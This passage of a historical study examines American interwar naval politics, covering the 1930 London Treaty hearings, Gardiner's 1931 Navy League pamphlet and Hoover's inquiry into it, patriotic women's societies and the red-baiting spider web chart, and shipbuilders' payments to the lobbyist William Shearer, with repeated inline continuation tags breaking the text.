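The navy's own experts doubted how much the larger gun mattered. When Hoover asked Jones in 1929 for figures to compare the two types, Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. Sailors could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, so it could deliver the same weight of shells, and he thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. Jones also had a bargaining reason to rate it highly, because this would give Britain's many light cruisers more weight in calculating parity. Still, his estimate makes it hard to describe the loss of five heavy cruisers as a disaster. The stronger argument for heavy cruisers was their range.

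Serving admirals were not free to attack the treaty in the newspapers. Time's *Sea Dogs* quotes a Washington correspondent of the Hearst newspapers who relied on "highly confidential naval circles, where admirals may not talk for publication". Admirals could lawfully speak at Senate hearings, where senators could summon them and ask for their professional opinions. Two Senate committees held hearings in May 1930, and most of the naval officers who appeared criticised the treaty. Jones opposed it, but Admiral William Pratt, who had helped to devise Hughes's plan in 1921, defended it, so senators who wanted to vote for the treaty could also cite an admiral.

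The hearings exposed an ambiguity in one article, which several admirals believed would let the United States replace old light cruisers with heavy ones. In response to their testimony, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee suggested that the governments exchange notes to settle the meaning. The notes confirmed that each type could be replaced only by the same type, which ruled out an interpretation the admirals might have preferred.

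The Senate consented to the treaty in July 1930 by 58 votes to 9, which left its opponents far short of the third they needed to block it. Some navy supporters blamed the peace movement. *London Treaty and American Naval Policy*, an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, described a campaign by "strongly intrenched societies" to reduce American armaments even at the expense of national interests. But the treaty also had the support of President Hoover, Pratt, and two senators who had helped negotiate it, the Republican David Reed and the Democrat Joseph Robinson.

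After losing the vote, the league changed its demand, much as the British league did, and pressed the government to build every ship the treaty allowed. It proposed a programme costing $767 million. By comparison, all the warships the United States had under construction late in 1931 were expected to cost about $175 million.

### The pamphlet of October 1931

The Depression turned this demand into a quarrel with the White House. In October 1931 Hoover and his navy secretary, Charles Francis Adams, began to cut the naval budget. At the same time, governments were considering a proposal by Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, for a one-year truce in naval building before the World Disarmament Conference. Gardiner objected to both the cuts and the truce.

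The league had prepared its usual sample speeches for Navy Day, on ratios, tonnage, parity and building plans, and the Navy Department had agreed to distribute them. When one reached the White House by chance, Hoover ordered Adams to withdraw them and to tell officers to keep to uncontroversial subjects. His own message on 27 October, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1976), warned against "extremists" on both sides, those who undermined support for necessary forces and those who wasted public money. He wrote that the navy's first task was to be strong enough, with the army, to prevent any invasion, and that a larger force would injure the economy and threaten the country's neighbours.

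This was a different standard from Gardiner's, because a fleet that could prevent an invasion of North America might be much smaller than one that could match Britain across the world's trade routes. The two men would have disagreed about whether the navy was big enough even if they had agreed on every figure.

On 28 October the league issued Gardiner's 14-page pamphlet, *The President and the Navy*. He accused Hoover of delaying cruisers before the London conference without an adequate British response, of reaching undisclosed agreements with Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, and of withholding negotiating records from the Senate. He also claimed that a one-year truce would give the British and Japanese an average gain of 17.5 per cent over the United States in smaller warships. He wrote that Hoover's efforts "at every turn" were meant "to restrict, to reduce and to starve the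 U. S. Navy".

The pamphlet's most famous phrase, "abysmal ignorance", referred only to Hoover's suggestion that warring navies should let ships carrying food pass unharmed. Gardiner replied that this showed ignorance of why navies existed. He argued that cutting off an enemy's food shortened wars, so protecting food ships would make for "bigger and bloodier wars".

Hoover read the attack in his morning newspaper and waited nine hours before replying. In his *Statement Announcing a Committee of Inquiry Into Misstatements* (1931), issued on 29 October, he promised a committee that would include league members, and said government agencies would "demonstrate these untruths and distortions of fact" to it. He expected Gardiner to correct his misstatements publicly and apologise. He also said the inquiry would absolve league members who had taken no part in the pamphlet, which gave them a reason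 to abandon Gardiner, their president.

The league's executive secretary refused to hand over the membership list without approval from its officials. Hoover announced in his *Statement on the Committee of Inquiry Into Misstatements* (1931) that he was waiting for it. Gardiner stood by what he had written. He said he would welcome an impartial investigation but was surprised that the president would appoint the investigators himself, because he considered investigating a job for Congress.

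Other members of the government joined in. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, read one page and said that it contained deliberate misstatements. Adams was silent at first, but the same week he began a separate dispute with the World Peace Foundation, a Boston organisation that supported naval limitation. The foundation had published League of Nations figures showing American naval spending of $553 million against Britain's $243 million. Adams accused it of misleading the public and gave figures of $375 million for the United States and $350 million for the British Empire, noting that the British figure omitted naval aviation. The next day he condemned the Navy League's methods and its personal attack on the president.

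### The committee of inquiry

Hoover appointed five men on 2 November. John Hays Hammond, Eliot Wadsworth and Ernest Lee Jahncke belonged to the league, but Jahncke was also the assistant secretary of the navy, and Time regarded all three as administration men. The others were William Castle, the under secretary of state, and Hugh Rodman, a retired admiral. Hoover told them to check Gardiner's factual claims against government records and not to consider his opinions or the wisdom of naval policy.

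The committee met in private at the Metropolitan Club in Washington for most of two days. Time reported that it took no testimony and relied on documents from the State and Navy Departments. The members elected Hammond chairman, and he signed their unanimous letter to Hoover on 6 November. The committee concluded that Gardiner's pamphlet contained "many inaccuracies, false assertions and erroneous conclusions" and that his view of Hoover's attitude to the navy was "wholly unwarranted".

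The procedure was unfair to Gardiner. Hoover had announced the result before he chose the committee's members, two of the five worked for him, and Gardiner had no hearing. But most of the factual points could be checked against treaties, budgets and shipyard records, and Gardiner was wrong on several of them.

| Point in dispute | Gardiner | Hoover's committee | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty ratio with Japan | 10:6 for the whole fleet | 10:6 for capital ships and aircraft carriers only | Gardiner was wrong |
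| London Treaty ratios | Already in effect | Not effective until 31 December 1936 | Gardiner was wrong |
| Cruisers that Hoover delayed in 1929 | Five | Three | Gardiner was wrong |
| Britain's response in 1929 | Not commensurate | Commensurate | Matter of judgement |
| One-year truce | Would halt 87,600 tons, including seven cruisers already building | Would halt new ships only | Gardiner was wrong |
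| Cuts to the naval budget | Threatened construction | Sixteen ships would continue; six destroyers postponed | Gardiner was partly right |
| Accepting more 6-inch cruisers | A concession to Britain | Naval opinion "far from unanimous" | Matter of judgement |

The error about the truce did the most damage to Gardiner's case. The proposed truce covered only ships that governments had not yet begun or contracted for, so it would not have stopped work on the 87,600 tons that the United States was already building. If it had, the country would have lost ground to navies that had already finished their ships. The committee found this error throughout the league's tables, and the 17.5 per cent figure appears to have depended on it. The committee also criticised Gardiner for using tables that he knew were out of date without telling readers.

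Gardiner's claim about the cruisers had some basis. Congress had provided for a first group of five in 1929, but the Navy Department had already laid down two, and Hoover held back only the other three. Shipyards later laid the keels of all three within the period Congress had allowed. In Britain, MacDonald suspended work on two cruisers, cancelled a submarine tender and two submarines, and slowed other construction. The committee said that this "proves" commensurate action, but whether two cruisers and some smaller vessels matched three American cruisers depends on how one values them. In making that judgement, the committee went beyond the fact-checking Hoover had asked for.

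The committee had less evidence on the question of secret agreements. Gardiner had written that Hoover and MacDonald "admittedly" made agreements they had not fully disclosed. The word was false, since nobody had admitted this. The committee then declared that no secret agreements existed, citing Hoover's July 1930 message to the Senate and a denial by Stimson. It was relying on the men Gardiner was accusing, and its members included Stimson's deputy, but Gardiner offered no evidence that either man was lying.

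The dispute over the Senate's access to the negotiating records was partly about wording. Gardiner claimed that the administration had refused to let the Foreign Relations Committee see the full record even in a closed session. The committee replied that any senator could see the confidential papers if he promised to keep them secret, and that several had done so. Reed and Robinson, who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, also knew the negotiations at first hand. Gardiner's charge was therefore misleading, although the president's secrecy condition meant that senators could only see the papers as individuals and the Senate could not use them as it wished.

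The committee had a good answer to the claim that Hoover was starving the navy. The government was building seven cruisers, an aircraft carrier, three submarines and five destroyers, and modernising three battleships for a further $30 million. The United States was building more tonnage of the types limited by treaty than any other country. Gardiner had exaggerated, but the committee conceded that the navy had postponed six destroyers. These were more than half of the destroyers that Congress had funded, and they were delayed to save money.

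### Who won?

Gardiner never gave Hoover the apology he wanted. The league's executive committee voted 7 to 1 to affirm "its faith in the statement issued". The dissenter, Henry Breckinridge, a Democrat and former assistant secretary of war, objected to the "unseemly and unjustified language" about the president but did not dispute Gardiner's figures. Hoover had hoped to separate Gardiner from the league's respectable, mainly Republican leadership, but failed.

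Those leaders voted before the inquiry reported, so their vote is little evidence of what they thought of the errors. After voting, the executive committee went to lunch at the Metropolitan Club, where Hoover's committee was holding its first meeting. The league kept Gardiner as president until 1933, so its leaders evidently did not consider him too discredited to continue.

The effect on ordinary members and on the league's funds is unknown. Gardiner probably gained publicity, since the dispute put a society with an income of $30,000 on the front pages. But he may also have lost authority, because the league relied mainly on its reputation for reliable figures to get the attention of congressmen and editors, and the government had now published a long list of its mistakes. In London, The Spectator's *Mr. Hoover's Critics* (1931) said that the committee had "exploded" the charges "in every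 detail". This was an overstatement, given the postponed destroyers and the questions of opinion that the committee had left alone, but it shows how the result looked to an outside observer.

The league lost that year's budget argument. Adams had first asked for $401 million. In November Time reported Hoover's final figure as $343 million, $17 million less than the navy was spending that year. This cut of just under 5 per cent was painful but did not starve the navy. Hoover was removing at least $350 million from the requests of all government departments to avoid raising taxes, and the navy's share was about a sixth of that. With the economy in such trouble, more accurate figures from Gardiner would probably not have changed the decision, and the league's $767 million programme had no chance under Hoover.

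The inquiry did, however, produce a useful statement. To refute the charge that Hoover was neglecting the navy, his committee declared that he did not intend to abandon the treaty ratios and that neither the truce nor the budget cuts would prevent the United States from eventually reaching them in every type of ship. The league had demanded this since the London Treaty came into force. The dispute was now about when to pay for the ships, and Congress did not provide money on that scale until the rebuilding of 1933–34, after Hoover had left office.

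## What did American veterans' and women's patriotic societies add to the campaign for cruisers?

An Act of February 1929 authorized the cruisers that Gardiner accused Hoover of delaying. The Navy League had wanted those ships, but it was a small society with $30,000 a year and could not show congressmen that many voters wanted them too. Veterans' and women's patriotic societies could, because they had large memberships and branches across the country. Many of their members had joined for reasons unrelated to ships.

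### How the societies came to naval building

Veterans of the First World War founded the American Legion in 1919. In *Dangerous Iowa Women*, Nielsen (1997) studied its post in Sioux City, Iowa, which had 1,600 members in 1926. The 203 men in her sample were 32 years old on average, and about a third had attended college, compared with 13 per cent of men in the county. Their houses were worth only a little more than the local average. She suggests that war service gave these men a sense of authority on military questions while they were still establishing themselves. The post also had a prize-winning band and a handsome magazine, so a veteran could enjoy membership without having an opinion on cruisers.

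The American Legion's leaders came to support a larger navy because of their anti-communism. They helped to police radicals during the Red Scare of 1919–20, and when Communists became harder to find they turned on pacifists, accusing them of disarming America for a Communist conquest. By that reasoning, any cut in the armed forces helped Moscow. In Iowa, though, the Legion's quarrel with pacifists was mainly about military training in schools.

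The Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR) admitted women descended from people who had supported the Revolution. According to *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s* (LoCasto and Sklar, 1998), the DAR avoided purely political work before the First World War and devoted itself to monuments and patriotic celebrations. During the war its members bought bonds and sent knitted clothing to sailors, and its leaders enjoyed the recognition. In 1925 the DAR set up a National Defense Committee, which promoted a strong army and navy, inspected school textbooks, and distributed patriotic literature in churches and libraries.

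That February, Claire Oliphant, president of the American Legion's women's auxiliary, brought sixteen women's societies to Washington for the first Women's Patriotic Conference on National Defense. It met every year until at least the 1950s. According to Erickson's *So much for men* (2004), 25 to 40 organisations usually took part, representing more than a million women. Delegates listened to long speeches, visited the White House for a photograph with the president, and passed resolutions that often reached newspapers and politicians.

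Oliphant and some of the other organisers had opposed votes for women. Erickson argues that national defence gave such women a way to use the vote without abandoning their belief that women's first duty was to guard the home. They were also sincerely afraid of communism, and they did not want Jane Addams and other reformers to be the only women the public heard on war and peace. Her evidence comes mostly from leaders, so it is less certain why ordinary delegates attended.

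Guest speakers at the conference, including senior officers and members of Congress, spoke about naval building. They called the navy the "first line of defense" and warned that the United States was behind Britain and Japan in building cruisers. They also praised the navy for teaching young men clean living and helping after natural disasters, which might appeal to mothers with no interest in tonnage. The programme also covered the army, immigration, Soviet Russia and the schools.

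The American Coalition of Patriotic Societies, a federation in which almost half the member groups were women's, was founded too late to do much for the cruiser campaign. Erickson dates its founding to 1929, the year the cruiser bill became law. Its founder, Fred Marvin, was already well known in patriotic circles as a lecturer and writer against radicals.

William Randolph Hearst's newspapers supported a large navy and distrusted agreements with European powers, though many readers bought them for the crime reports and comics. In September 1928 they published a confidential French letter about a naval compromise between Britain and France. American navalists regarded the compromise as an attempt to restrict the large cruisers their own navy needed.

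### The cruiser bill

In December 1927, after the Geneva conference failed, Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur asked Congress for 71 ships, the largest naval programme since 1916. *American Naval Bill*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes his cost estimate as "purely speculative". Wilbur set no date for starting or finishing the ships.

| | Wilbur's proposal, December 1927 | House committee, February 1928 | Act of February 1929 |
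|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Aircraft carriers | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Destroyer leaders | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Submarines | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | $740 million | $274 million | Up to $274 million |
| Timetable | None | Cruisers begun within three years | All begun before July 1931 |

The bill called the cruisers "light", but they were 10,000-ton ships, a type the London Treaty later classed as heavy. President Coolidge told reporters that the original 25 would mostly replace old ships, raising the number of American cruisers only from 40 to 43. The programme was therefore less aggressive than it looked, but still very expensive.

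The House Naval Affairs Committee, whose members generally favoured the navy, cut the programme by nearly two thirds. Papers Past's *Big Cut in Naval Proposals* explains that they rejected the submarines because the United States already had more submarine tonnage than any other country. They left out the destroyer leaders because Congress had authorised twelve in 1916 and could still fund them. Many members also did not want to commit to so many ships before the next naval conference, due in 1931.

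However, they were stricter than Coolidge about the ships they kept. They set a deadline for starting construction, which the earlier, longer list had lacked, and required the secretary of the navy to submit estimates every year, so that the bill would not become "merely a paper programme". They also let the president suspend construction if the powers agreed on new limits. The navy's supporters had accepted fewer ships, but the government would find it harder to postpone them.

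Coolidge disliked the publicity on both sides. His *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (1928) records him complaining in January that people interested in defence used "inflammatory statements" to get their money, while the Post Office obtained over $700 million without alarming anybody. In February he said that letters were reaching him from both sides and that he understood there was "something of a propaganda" against any naval building. His remarks show that people were lobbying the White House, but not whether the lobbying changed any votes.

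The House passed the smaller bill in March 1928. On 26 May the Senate voted 44 to 22 against it without debate, and newspapers reported that it had rejected the bill. But the same bill was still available when Congress returned, so the senators had probably only refused to take it up. They were in a hurry to leave Washington before the party conventions, so the vote is weak evidence of how many of them opposed the cruisers.

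### Coolidge and the final vote

On 11 November 1928 Coolidge gave his *Address at the Observance of the Tenth Anniversary of the Armistice* (1928) at an American Legion ceremony in Washington. He blamed Britain for the failure at Geneva, saying that the Americans had proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers while the British had asked for at least 425,000. He also calculated that when both countries had completed their existing programmes, Britain would have 68 cruisers and the United States 40, 22 of them nearly obsolete. He did not say how many of the British ships were old, which made the comparison inexact.

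He also repeated the General Board's points about overseas bases and armed merchant ships, and concluded that the United States was entitled to more warships than a country with those advantages. Taken literally, this was a claim to superiority over Britain, although the usual American demand was for equality. In the same speech he praised the Kellogg–Briand Pact and said he still hoped for further limits on navies.

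The big-navy side made quick use of the speech. The next day the General Board called for a navy "second to none" and for cruisers only of the 10,000-ton type with 8-inch guns. Dominion's *Naval Programme* (1928) reported that on 24 November Paul McNutt, the Legion's national commander, endorsed the programme as "America's answer" to Geneva. The Legion had given Coolidge an audience and then repeated his argument, but it did not convert him, since he had asked for a much larger programme eleven months before.

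By early 1929 the main dispute was about the deadline for beginning the ships, because Coolidge wanted to decide the timing himself. The Senate refused, rejected an attempt to cut the number of cruisers from fifteen to nine, and passed the bill by 68 votes to 12. Papers Past's *The Naval Race* dates the vote to 5 February, while Voteview's roll-call record, *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 152*, gives 4 February. Coolidge signed the bill on 13 February.

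U.S. Congress' *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) provided for five cruisers in each of three fiscal years, at no more than $17 million each, and a carrier at no more than $19 million. It asked the president to encourage a new agreement on naval limitation and let him suspend construction of any of the ships if he signed one. A senator could therefore vote for the cruisers as a way to get Britain to accept a treaty. The 68 senators in the majority must have had quite different hopes for the ships.

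Despite the deadline, Congress still had to provide the money. Soon after signing, Coolidge asked for only about half of what congressional leaders wanted to start building the ships, and his successor, Hoover, was even less eager.

### The spider web chart

Besides asking for ships, the patriotic societies told the public that women who campaigned for disarmament were helping international communism. This charge dated from an earlier argument about the army.

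The main target was the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, founded in 1919 with Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, as its president. It opposed the National Defense Act of 1920, which provided for a large peacetime army. Sklar and Baker (1998), in *How Did Women Peace Activists Respond to "Red Scare" Attacks*, trace the public campaign against the league to speaking tours by John W. Weeks, the secretary of war, who encouraged other military men to join in, including Brigadier-General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service.

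Lucia Maxwell, a DAR member who worked as Fries's librarian, compiled the spider web chart from material in his library. Erickson dates the first version to 1922. The chart became famous when Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, printed Maxwell's *Spider Web Chart* (1924). Some versions named as many as seventeen women's organisations and twenty women. Lines showed which women belonged to which organisations and were meant to suggest that all of them were working together for international socialism.

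This was poor evidence because active women commonly belonged to several clubs, so Maxwell could have drawn a similar web for almost any cause. Her chart included the League of Women Voters and the Young Women's Christian Association, and an early version even included the DAR. Fay's *The Spider Web* (1927), a later chart by another compiler, listed Harvard, Yale, the Department of Labor and Congress.

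The Women's Joint Congressional Committee, a lobbying coalition attacked in the chart, traced the chart to the Chemical Warfare Service and complained to Weeks. Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the largest women's suffrage organisation, published the correspondence in *Poison Propaganda* (1924). The discovery exposed the War Department's part in the campaign, but patriotic societies kept distributing the chart.

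Some contemporaries thought that officers were using the Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR), much as the Admiralty found the British Navy League useful. One observer said that military men felt unable to attack a group of women themselves, so they looked for other women to do it. Erickson thinks both sides benefited. The women gained information, prestige and access to officials, and they made their own decisions in private.

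### Blacklists and dissent

The DAR moved further to the right in the mid-1920s under its president general, Grace Brosseau. Its members distributed *The Common Enemy*, an anonymous pamphlet claiming that more than two hundred organisations were serving a world revolutionary movement. The writer treated liberals and "ultra-pacifists" as sharing the Communists' aims, including abolishing government, religion and the family.

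The Women's International League usually answered such charges by letter, one claim at a time, and Addams thought public protest was futile. Catt disagreed, and in *An Open Letter to the D.A.R.* (1927) she pointed out that she was not a member of Addams's organisation and did not support all its policies. She then went through its resolutions, noting that the League had never proposed that the United States disarm first and had voted down a pledge to refuse all service in wartime. A resolution against "property privileges" called for land reform and inheritance taxes, which Americans already had.

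Catt convincingly answered the charge of communism, but the organisation did have radical views about war. In 1919 its international congress had urged members to work for an agreement among women to refuse to support war with "money, work, or propaganda". Catt conceded that the resolution was unclear and stressed that the American section had not acted on it. A supporter of a large navy could reasonably object to the resolution without believing that Moscow had inspired it.

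Coolidge had praised both sides that year. In January he sent a warm letter to a Chicago dinner where two thousand people honoured Addams. In April he congratulated the DAR on its belief in "adequate military defense", as the magazine column reprinted in Walker's *Editorial Comment on D.A.R* (1927) shows. He evidently did not believe Addams was a danger to the country, but he said nothing to stop her accusers.

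The DAR's leaders faced opposition from their own members too. Helen Tufts Bailie, a member from Cambridge, Massachusetts, found in 1927 that DAR officers kept lists of "doubtful speakers". SNAC's biographical entry *Bailie, Helen Tufts, 1874-1962* gives some of the names, including Addams, the journalist William Allen White and the educator Mary Woolley. Bailie made the lists public in February 1928 and wrote a pamphlet against them. Eleanor St. Omer Roy, a charter member of her DAR chapter and the office secretary of the Women's International League, protested the same month.

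The leaders silenced the protest at the DAR's annual congress that April. Time quoted Bailie's comparison of the leaders' victory to Bunker Hill, which the British won in 1775 at a heavy cost. Observers cited by Time said most members had neither known nor cared much about the policy. In June the national board voted unanimously to expel Bailie. The New York Times' *D. A. R. Drops Mrs. Bailie* reported the board's complaint that she had made statements "derogatory to the good name of the society". Bailie replied in *Truth and Justice vs. the D. A. R. Court Martial* (1928) that the leaders, not she, had injured it.

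### Did the attacks weaken the peace groups?

The clearest evidence of damage comes from Sioux City, where an organiser quietly recruited a branch of the Women's International League in April 1926, while Congress was considering a bill against compulsory military training in schools and colleges. Nielsen identified twelve members, with an average age of 53. Seven of the ten whose education she could trace had been to college, and the homes they owned were worth, on average, more than twice as much as those of Legion members.

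The Legion post's magazine called the local women's organisation "vicious and unpatriotic" and claimed it was directly affiliated with the Soviet government, but described the women themselves as respectable citizens whom others had deceived. Dorothy Detzer, the organisation's national secretary, came from Washington that October and went through the article sentence by sentence with two Legion officers, one of whom promised a retraction. When the women boasted about this, the post's executive committee reaffirmed the charges. The magazine apparently printed a retraction in the end, with bitter comments.

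Pressure from other women probably mattered as much. The DAR's state regent and a state officer of the League of Women Voters supported a Legion resolution against the branch, and DAR members defeated some of the branch's women in the local League of Women Voters because of their peace work. In May 1927 one member, Elizabeth Hutton, wrote to Addams that "we are about on our last legs". The branch seems to have disappeared soon afterwards.

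Sioux City may not have been typical. Its Legion post was among the three largest in Iowa and wanted to clear the town of a reputation for radicalism, because other members had refused to hold the 1920 state convention there. A branch of a dozen women might have failed even without an attack. The women's wealth also protected them from worse treatment. *Treason is Treason* (Nehls 2007) describes how Iowa Legion members harassed the touring socialist Ida Crouch-Hazlett and interrupted her speeches in 1921.

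Historians disagree about the national effect of the attacks. According to *Battling Miss Bolsheviki*, a study of conservative women's activism, they made respected reformers politically unacceptable and led most women's clubs to drop their social welfare campaigns. The historian Nancy Cott, as summarised in Alexander Street's bibliography *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s*, instead emphasises disagreements among the women themselves. The two explanations are compatible, since in Sioux City the accusations gave women who already disagreed a reason to exclude each other.

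Sklar and Baker argue that the Women's International League proved its credibility by surviving. Survival alone does not show that the league escaped harm, because it might have grown faster without the attacks. But the attacks did not drive its leaders out of public life, and Addams won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1931. The wider peace movement was also strong enough in 1928 to see the Kellogg–Briand Pact signed.

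There is less evidence that the attacks rallied people to the peace groups. They did produce a protest committee inside the DAR, and in May some people on the blacklist held a party in New York, sponsored by the liberal weekly *The Nation*. Bailie told the guests that many DAR members wanted to drive out the "keyhole men", apparently a pun on the Keymen, one of Fred Marvin's organisations. The DAR's leaders expelled her in June. The DAR and the Legion's auxiliary continued to run the Women's Patriotic Conference together until 1933.

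## How much of the campaign did shipbuilders and arms firms pay for?

Disarmament campaigners claimed that private arms firms were behind the demand for warships, much as the patriotic societies claimed that Moscow was behind the peace movement. By the early 1930s critics were calling these firms "merchants of death" and accusing them of spreading war scares and wrecking disarmament talks to win orders. The accusation combines two claims, that the firms paid for big-navy propaganda and that the propaganda changed what governments did. The evidence for payment is good, mainly because a lobbyist named William B. Shearer sued three American shipbuilders in 1929 for fees he said they owed him.

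### Shearer at Geneva

Shearer appeared in Washington in 1924 as a naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo. According to Time's *Army & Navy* column, he asked a court that year to stop the navy from sinking the battleship *Washington* under the Washington Treaty, and later admitted that Hearst had paid for the attempt. He also publicised what he said were naval secrets, including a war game in which the British fleet destroyed the American one in 80 minutes. Shearer was campaigning for more ships at least two years before the shipbuilders are known to have hired him.

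Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock, and American Brown Boveri, which owned the New York Shipbuilding yard, hired William B. Shearer in December 1926 for $7,500 to promote American merchant shipping. The following spring they hired him again, for $25,000, to attend the Geneva conference on cruisers. These figures come from a letter by Eugene Grace, president of Bethlehem Steel, printed with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929). The Geneva fee was nearly as much as the Navy League of the United States collected from its members in a year.

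Shearer spent six weeks at Geneva, where he gave journalists a daily handout with tables of naval strength. He did not tell them who was paying him. From the conference, he wrote to the secretary of the Church Peace Union that he did not represent "any company of any kind".

*Time* later printed several correspondents' recollections. Wythe Williams of *The New York Times* wrote that many of them had suspected what Shearer was, but hardly any refused to look at his handouts, and British reporters who checked his figures admitted they were correct. Hugh Gibson, the ambassador who led the American delegation, reportedly also called the figures correct a year later.

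An argument could mislead even when its figures were accurate. In October 1929 Lord Bridgeman, the former navy minister, complained about Shearer's activities in a letter to *The Times*. According to the cable report *Against Britain*, he described a "gross misrepresentation" of British aims and recalled that his statement accepting the American claim to parity had been deliberately distorted.

After Geneva, Shearer went back to lobbying Congress. While the House was considering the cruiser bill in 1928, he handed out yellow pamphlets attacking the British and reused his material from the conference. James McClintic, a member of the House Naval Affairs Committee, said in a telegram that Shearer had often come to him with these arguments and had never mentioned that shipbuilders were paying him. The telegram appears with Hoover's *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William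 B. Shearer* (1929). Shearer evidently failed to persuade McClintic, who gave a speech in the House criticising the navy's conduct at Geneva.

### The lawsuit and the Senate hearings

In the summer of 1929 Shearer sued the three firms in New York. He said they had paid him $51,230 and still owed him $257,655 for three years' work, which included writing articles, making speeches and interviewing officials. *Time*'s *National Affairs* pages reported him as saying that he had spent "well up in six figures" to break up the conference. He could hardly have spent that much out of the money he admitted receiving, so he was either exaggerating or had other backers.

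President Hoover was then negotiating with Britain about the next naval conference. On 6 September he condemned shipbuilders who secretly tried to influence opinion in favour of larger armaments, and asked the attorney general what action the government could take. He distinguished this from open campaigning, which he called every American's right. The Spectator (1929) called the lawsuit tactically convenient for him.

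The firms admitted hiring Shearer but said that he had gone to Geneva only as an observer. Clinton Bardo, president of New York Shipbuilding, said his company had needed news of the negotiations that press reports did not contain. Grace wrote that he and Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, had not heard of Shearer until December 1927, when they learned that a vice-president had hired him. They then ended the arrangement because it broke the company's rule against propaganda on naval policy. Senator William Borah, whose resolution had started the Senate inquiry, did not believe that anyone had hired Shearer merely to observe.

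Three senators held the hearings from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930. One of them, Joseph Robinson, helped negotiate the London Treaty soon afterwards. The published record, the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930), also covers Shearer's work at the preparatory meetings for the disarmament conference. Borah had wanted a much broader inquiry into naval propaganda. Richard Washburn Child, a former ambassador to Italy, wanted the senators to examine the peace lobby's funds too.

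Bardo testified that the three firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the cable report *Big Navies*, which is close to Shearer's own figure. The two engagements that Grace described account for only $32,500, leaving some $14,000 for other work. Bardo also said that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 to get Congress to pass the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which subsidised commercial shipping. That was about three times what the three firms had paid Shearer.

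The witnesses disagreed about Shearer's influence. Drew Pearson, a journalist who had been at Geneva, testified that Shearer had seemed a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill and had often been with the naval experts (Poverty Bay Herald, *U.S. Naval Scandal*, 1929). Williams wrote that if the firms had hired Shearer to help wreck the conference, people at Geneva would have thought he earned his money. But Williams also said Shearer was on good terms with every American delegate except Gibson and Admiral Hilary Jones, the two who led the negotiations. Jones said he had seen Shearer only once and had never spoken to him.

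Shearer had taken credit for the conference's failure in 1927, and his lawsuit depended on showing that he had done valuable work. But *Naval Propagandist* reported that he told the senators he did not claim to have broken up the conference, and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail. He had a motive to exaggerate his role when he took credit and to play it down before the senators, so neither version is reliable.

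### The Nye Committee and the shipyards

From 1934 to 1936, a second Senate inquiry, chaired by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, examined the whole arms industry. Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League, who had argued with the Sioux City Legion in 1926, helped persuade him to start it, according to the Boston Public Library. The committee heard 67 witnesses over 38 days on naval shipbuilding alone.

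According to the Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), the Navy gave the three big shipbuilders $53.7 million of work a few months before the Geneva conference opened, and the companies admitted that they had an interest in the conference's failure. Their profits on these orders were 36.9 per cent for the cruiser *Chester*, 35 per cent for the *Augusta* and *Houston*, and 25.4 per cent for the *Northampton*, or about $10.7 million for the four ships. These were the companies' own figures, and the committee lacked the staff to audit them.

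Naval officials had given congressional committees a much lower figure for the *Chester*, $983,000, than the $2.9 million the builder reported to Nye. Nye's committee also doubted that the yards competed for orders. Two shipbuilders, including Bardo, had written down the names of the low bidders in 1933 weeks before the Navy opened the bids. Bardo admitted discussing the ships he wanted with his two main competitors. The committee concluded that "if there were no conversations about bidding among them, there was telepathy," though it had no proof of an explicit agreement.

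The committee collected Shearer's boasts about his lobbying. He had called his Geneva campaign "fast and vicious" and claimed that eight 10,000-ton cruisers were under construction because of his activities. The committee reported that he had promoted a war scare with Britain in 1928 and 1929 while shipbuilders were paying him, and that Hearst had paid him $5,000 in 1929. It also noticed discrepancies between what the shipbuilders said in 1929 and what they told Nye.

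The Navy and the yards helped each other. Shearer testified that Admiral William Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva and that he had received secret naval information. Pratt later defended the London Treaty before the Senate, so if Shearer was telling the truth, even an officer who favoured limitation found him useful. The committee found signs that the Navy used the shipbuilders as a lobby. In 1933 naval officials asked labour groups to support spending $238 million of public works money on ships, which the yards also wanted.

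Shipbuilders and navalists did not always want the same thing. Navalists wanted cruisers no matter who built them. The committee's preliminary studies suggested that the government's navy yards could build one for about $2 million less than private yards. The committee reported that the vice-president of Newport News would rather have seen the whole naval bill fail than let the navy yards have part of the money.

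The committee's summary of its lobbying findings discusses Shearer, Hearst, a newspaper syndicate and several company agents, but does not mention the Navy League. The league could still have taken money from shipbuilders, since the committee admitted that it had not investigated the firms' political activity thoroughly. But hostile senators with access to company witnesses had a strong incentive to publicise any large payment. The league's small income also suggests that shipbuilders gave it little.

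The committee's members agreed that the industry needed strict regulation, and a majority wanted the government to build all its own warships. In 1935 the committee also drafted *A Bill to Prevent Collusion in the Making of Contracts*, which would have made the shipbuilding lobby's activities public. The Shipbuilders Council of America responded to the proposed government monopoly with a 105-page study, *Commercial shipyards and the navy* (1937). Congress did not adopt the monopoly.

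### Arms firms and the British leagues

British critics made similar accusations. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, 90 per cent of those who answered wanted an international agreement banning the manufacture and sale of arms for private profit. The government appointed a Royal Commission on the subject, and it held 22 public sessions in 1935 and 1936. Thompson's chapter *Rearmament, the merchants of death and the preparation for war* describes what the commission and Noel-Baker's book *The Private Manufacture of Armaments* (1936) revealed about the two leagues.

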